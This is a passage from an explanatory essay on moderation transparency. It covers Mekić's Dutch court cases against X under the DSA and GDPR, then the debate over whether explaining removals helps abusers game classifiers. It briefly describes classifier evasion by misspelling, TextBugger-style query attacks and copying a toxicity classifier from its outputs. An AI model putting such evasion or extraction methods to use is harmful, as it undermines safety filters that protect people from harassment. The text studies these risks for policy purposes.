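| The restriction and its duration | None | A temporary restriction that X lifted after a few days, without its extent or exact dates |
| The facts behind it | None | The post of 11 October, with no complaint from a third party |
| Any use of automation | None | X scans posts automatically |
| The law or rule applied | None | A possible link to child sexual exploitation, but no specific contract term |
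| How to appeal | None | None |

Even the letter revealed little about the classifier. Mekić could guess which word had caused the problem, but he could not tell whether it would have passed in another sentence or how far the post was from the threshold. An abuser would have learned only that X checks for one of the most obvious terms on the subject.

The explanation was much more useful for finding the mistake. X also said it had sent Mekić an email in November 2023 describing safeguards meant to spare journalists and researchers. In court, X described Mekić as a journalist writing a doctorate on automated decisions, so the safeguards had failed to protect the kind of person they were meant for.

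### The two judgments of July 2024

Mekić brought two cases without a lawyer. In the small-claims case, the Court of Amsterdam (2024) ruled on 5 July 2024 that X had breached Article 17. X argued that it had sent enough information and that explaining every restriction was disproportionate on a platform of its size. The judge replied that the DSA puts additional transparency duties on large platforms and that X couldn't use its size as an excuse. The judgment records no argument from X that explanations help people evade detection.

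The court refused to make a declaration about Article 17 because Mekić by then knew the reason for the restriction and had claimed no harm from the missing explanation. It did declare that X had broken its contract with him. It awarded him $1.87, the share of his subscription for the days X hid his account, and ordered X to give him a proper point of contact. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, called this the first damages award under the DSA, but the judge based it on the contract.

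The second case concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to see the data a company holds about them and to get useful information about the logic of fully automated decisions that affect them significantly. The same court, under its Dutch name, had decided it a day earlier (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024).

X argued that the decision wasn't automated, since people had set the parameters of its detection system. The court disagreed because no person had taken part in the decision to restrict this account. The court described a system that selects posts by certain words, which is more than X had explained in its letter.

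X also said that full access would expose trade secrets, which it feared Mekić would publish. The court found this argument far too general. It noted that Mekić hadn't asked for the algorithm and had no right to it through such a request. But X had to tell him which factors went into the decision and give him its labels and "reputation scores" for his account, along with his entries in Guano, an internal log of every action taken on an account. The court set a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay.

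X offered to provide some of the information in August 2024 if Mekić signed a confidentiality agreement, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*. Mekić refused. In March 2025 the district court declined to lift or reduce the penalty, finding that X could have complied but had chosen to provide only limited information.

### X's evasion argument on appeal

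X eventually released the Guano log, but with large parts blacked out, and it appealed. According to Irion and colleagues, X argued at a hearing in September 2025 that full access would let abusers compare a log with the posts it referred to and work out which keywords the system detected. X also warned that abusers could use a ruling for Mekić as a precedent to request their own logs.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the log without the redactions and ruled on 14 April 2026. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) describes how it weighed each kind of information:

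- X had to show Mekić the labels that marked content as unsuitable for work. It had not explained how showing them to this user would help anyone get around its systems.
- The advertising labels reflected only a level of reliability and didn't reveal how the system worked.
- The spam filter's labels were few and partly out of date, and X had not shown that disclosing them would create a concrete risk.
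- X could withhold its employees' names and the exact times of automated actions. Bot operators might exploit knowledge of how fast its systems respond, so the date was enough.

The exception for times limits information much as rounding a score does. A time recorded to the second can take 86,400 values in a day, so giving only the date withholds up to log₂ 86,400 ≈ 16.4 bits per entry. Mekić could still check what X had done to his account, but a bot operator with a similar log couldn't measure how many seconds a spam post lasts before the filter reacts.

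The daily penalty remained in force with no upper limit, according to EFE's *Un tribunal neerlandés obliga a X a revelar uso de datos*. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, Van Bruggen (2026), the state secretary for justice, told parliament that X had to comply immediately. She saw the ruling as an application of existing law to one set of facts and concluded from it that companies can refuse access only in exceptional circumstances.

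Such logs may still be harmful, even though the court found that X hadn't proved its case. Irion and colleagues argue that Guano records the results of moderation, not its logic, and that reconstructing the logic would take large-scale, repeated analysis. But extraction attacks need only results, and Wang and colleagues copied a toxicity classifier using 1,000 of its answers. If a log recorded a label for each of an account's posts, a prolific user could get that many with one request.

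Irion and colleagues' practical objections are more convincing. X can ask for proof of identity if it doubts who is making a request, which would deter many abusers, and it can refuse some requests from repeat offenders. GDPR requests are also a slow way to probe a filter, because a company has a month to answer and the filter may have changed by then, whereas an attacker could send Perspective a query every second. Irion and colleagues also point out that users can often discover a restriction by searching for their own posts, and that Article 17 already entitles them to much of what the log contains.

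### Who pays for secrecy?

X could have argued more strongly for secrecy by pointing out that an explanation is more useful to someone who can use it repeatedly. A site can't tell whether an honest commenter or a harasser is reading its notice. If the notice names "idiot" as the reason for removing "Only an idiot cooks rice like that", an honest commenter corrects one comment, while a harasser can look for a misspelling that passes, use it in thousands of comments and teach it to others.

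Even an explanation that only points to the offending words saves an attacker effort. In the worked example of TextBugger, 15 of the 26 queries went into finding the sentence and the words that mattered. A notice that quoted the insult would have made those queries unnecessary.

But secrecy most burdens people with few resources, many of whom are honest. A determined abuser can check posts from a second account, replace banned accounts and practise on a downloaded model. An ordinary user has one account and no reason to suspect a hidden restriction, so they can't appeal against it. Without those appeals, the platform also loses corrections that would have improved its classifier.

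Legal scholars disagree about how far the risk of gaming justifies secrecy. In *The Algorithm Game* (2018), Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky describe how people change their behaviour to get a better result from an algorithm, and how its operator adjusts it in response. They argue that the law encourages some of these moves and discourages others, with mixed effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and personal autonomy. On this view, a duty to explain can't be judged only by whether it makes gaming easier.

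Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg are more sceptical of secrecy, arguing in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that disclosure enables harmful gaming in fewer situations than decision-makers tend to suggest. The risk depends largely on whether people can change what an algorithm measures without changing the quality it is supposed to detect.

An author can get an insult past a text classifier by changing the spelling, but someone who learns that a site forbids personal insults and stops insulting people has complied with the rule. This is a good reason to tell users which passage broke which rule while keeping scores and word weights private. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act roughly follows this division.

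There is little direct evidence that explanations have increased evasion. EvoHarmBench provides none because its rewriter always received the moderator's reasons. Evidence from real users suggests the opposite. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert studied 32 million Reddit posts in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019) and found that explaining removals was associated with lower odds of future removals.

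That result is encouraging but ambiguous, because users have fewer posts removed whether they learn to follow the rules or to hide violations. Reddit's moderators also chose when to explain, so the users who got explanations may have differed from the rest. A better test would give reasons to a random half of users and have human readers judge whether users' later posts obeyed the rules or disguised violations.

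### Auditors need answers too

Researchers looking for bias have to probe classifiers much as attackers do. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation APIs. They found that the classifiers often relied on group names, such as "black", to predict hate speech. All five missed too much coded hate speech, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. They also flagged too many posts that argued against hate or used reclaimed slurs.

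These results concern the APIs, not the websites that use them, but they reveal errors that an overall accuracy figure would hide and that individual appeals would be slow to uncover. One user can show that a site wrongly removed a post about a mosque, but showing that the site removes posts about mosques more often than posts about churches requires many comparable posts.

Defences against attackers can also hinder auditors. An auditor who swaps "mosque" for "church" in thousands of otherwise identical sentences creates the near-copies that Blacklight rejects. Auditors also have to submit hateful text to see whether a filter catches it, so a service that bans accounts for flagged queries would soon ban theirs.

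Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data from very large platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). They can apply through a national regulator for internal data to study risks to society, such as threats to fundamental rights. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure. Researchers can also get data that is already public on the platform, with fewer formalities. Public data omits posts a filter has removed, the same gap that misleads users who copy surviving posts.

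Platforms have resisted even the simpler route. X refused to give public data to Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin organisation that wanted to study the Hungarian elections. Hausfeld, a law firm that helped to challenge the refusal, calls it unlawful in *Data access under the DSA* and reports a landmark ruling from the Berlin Court of Appeal. In *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the DSA. One was X's treatment of researchers. Its terms barred them from collecting public data independently, for example by scraping.

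Under Article 40, a platform can ask the regulator to change a request for internal data if granting it would seriously weaken the service's security or expose trade secrets, but it has to propose another way to meet the researchers' need. The regulator then decides, even if the platform fears that the data would help people evade moderation.

Article 40 provides for access to data but doesn't give researchers a general right to query a platform's live classifier with test posts. Terms of service such as TikTok's in the US also prohibit reverse engineering without written approval. A researcher who wants to know how a filter treats a new sentence may therefore have to post it from an ordinary account and risk a ban.
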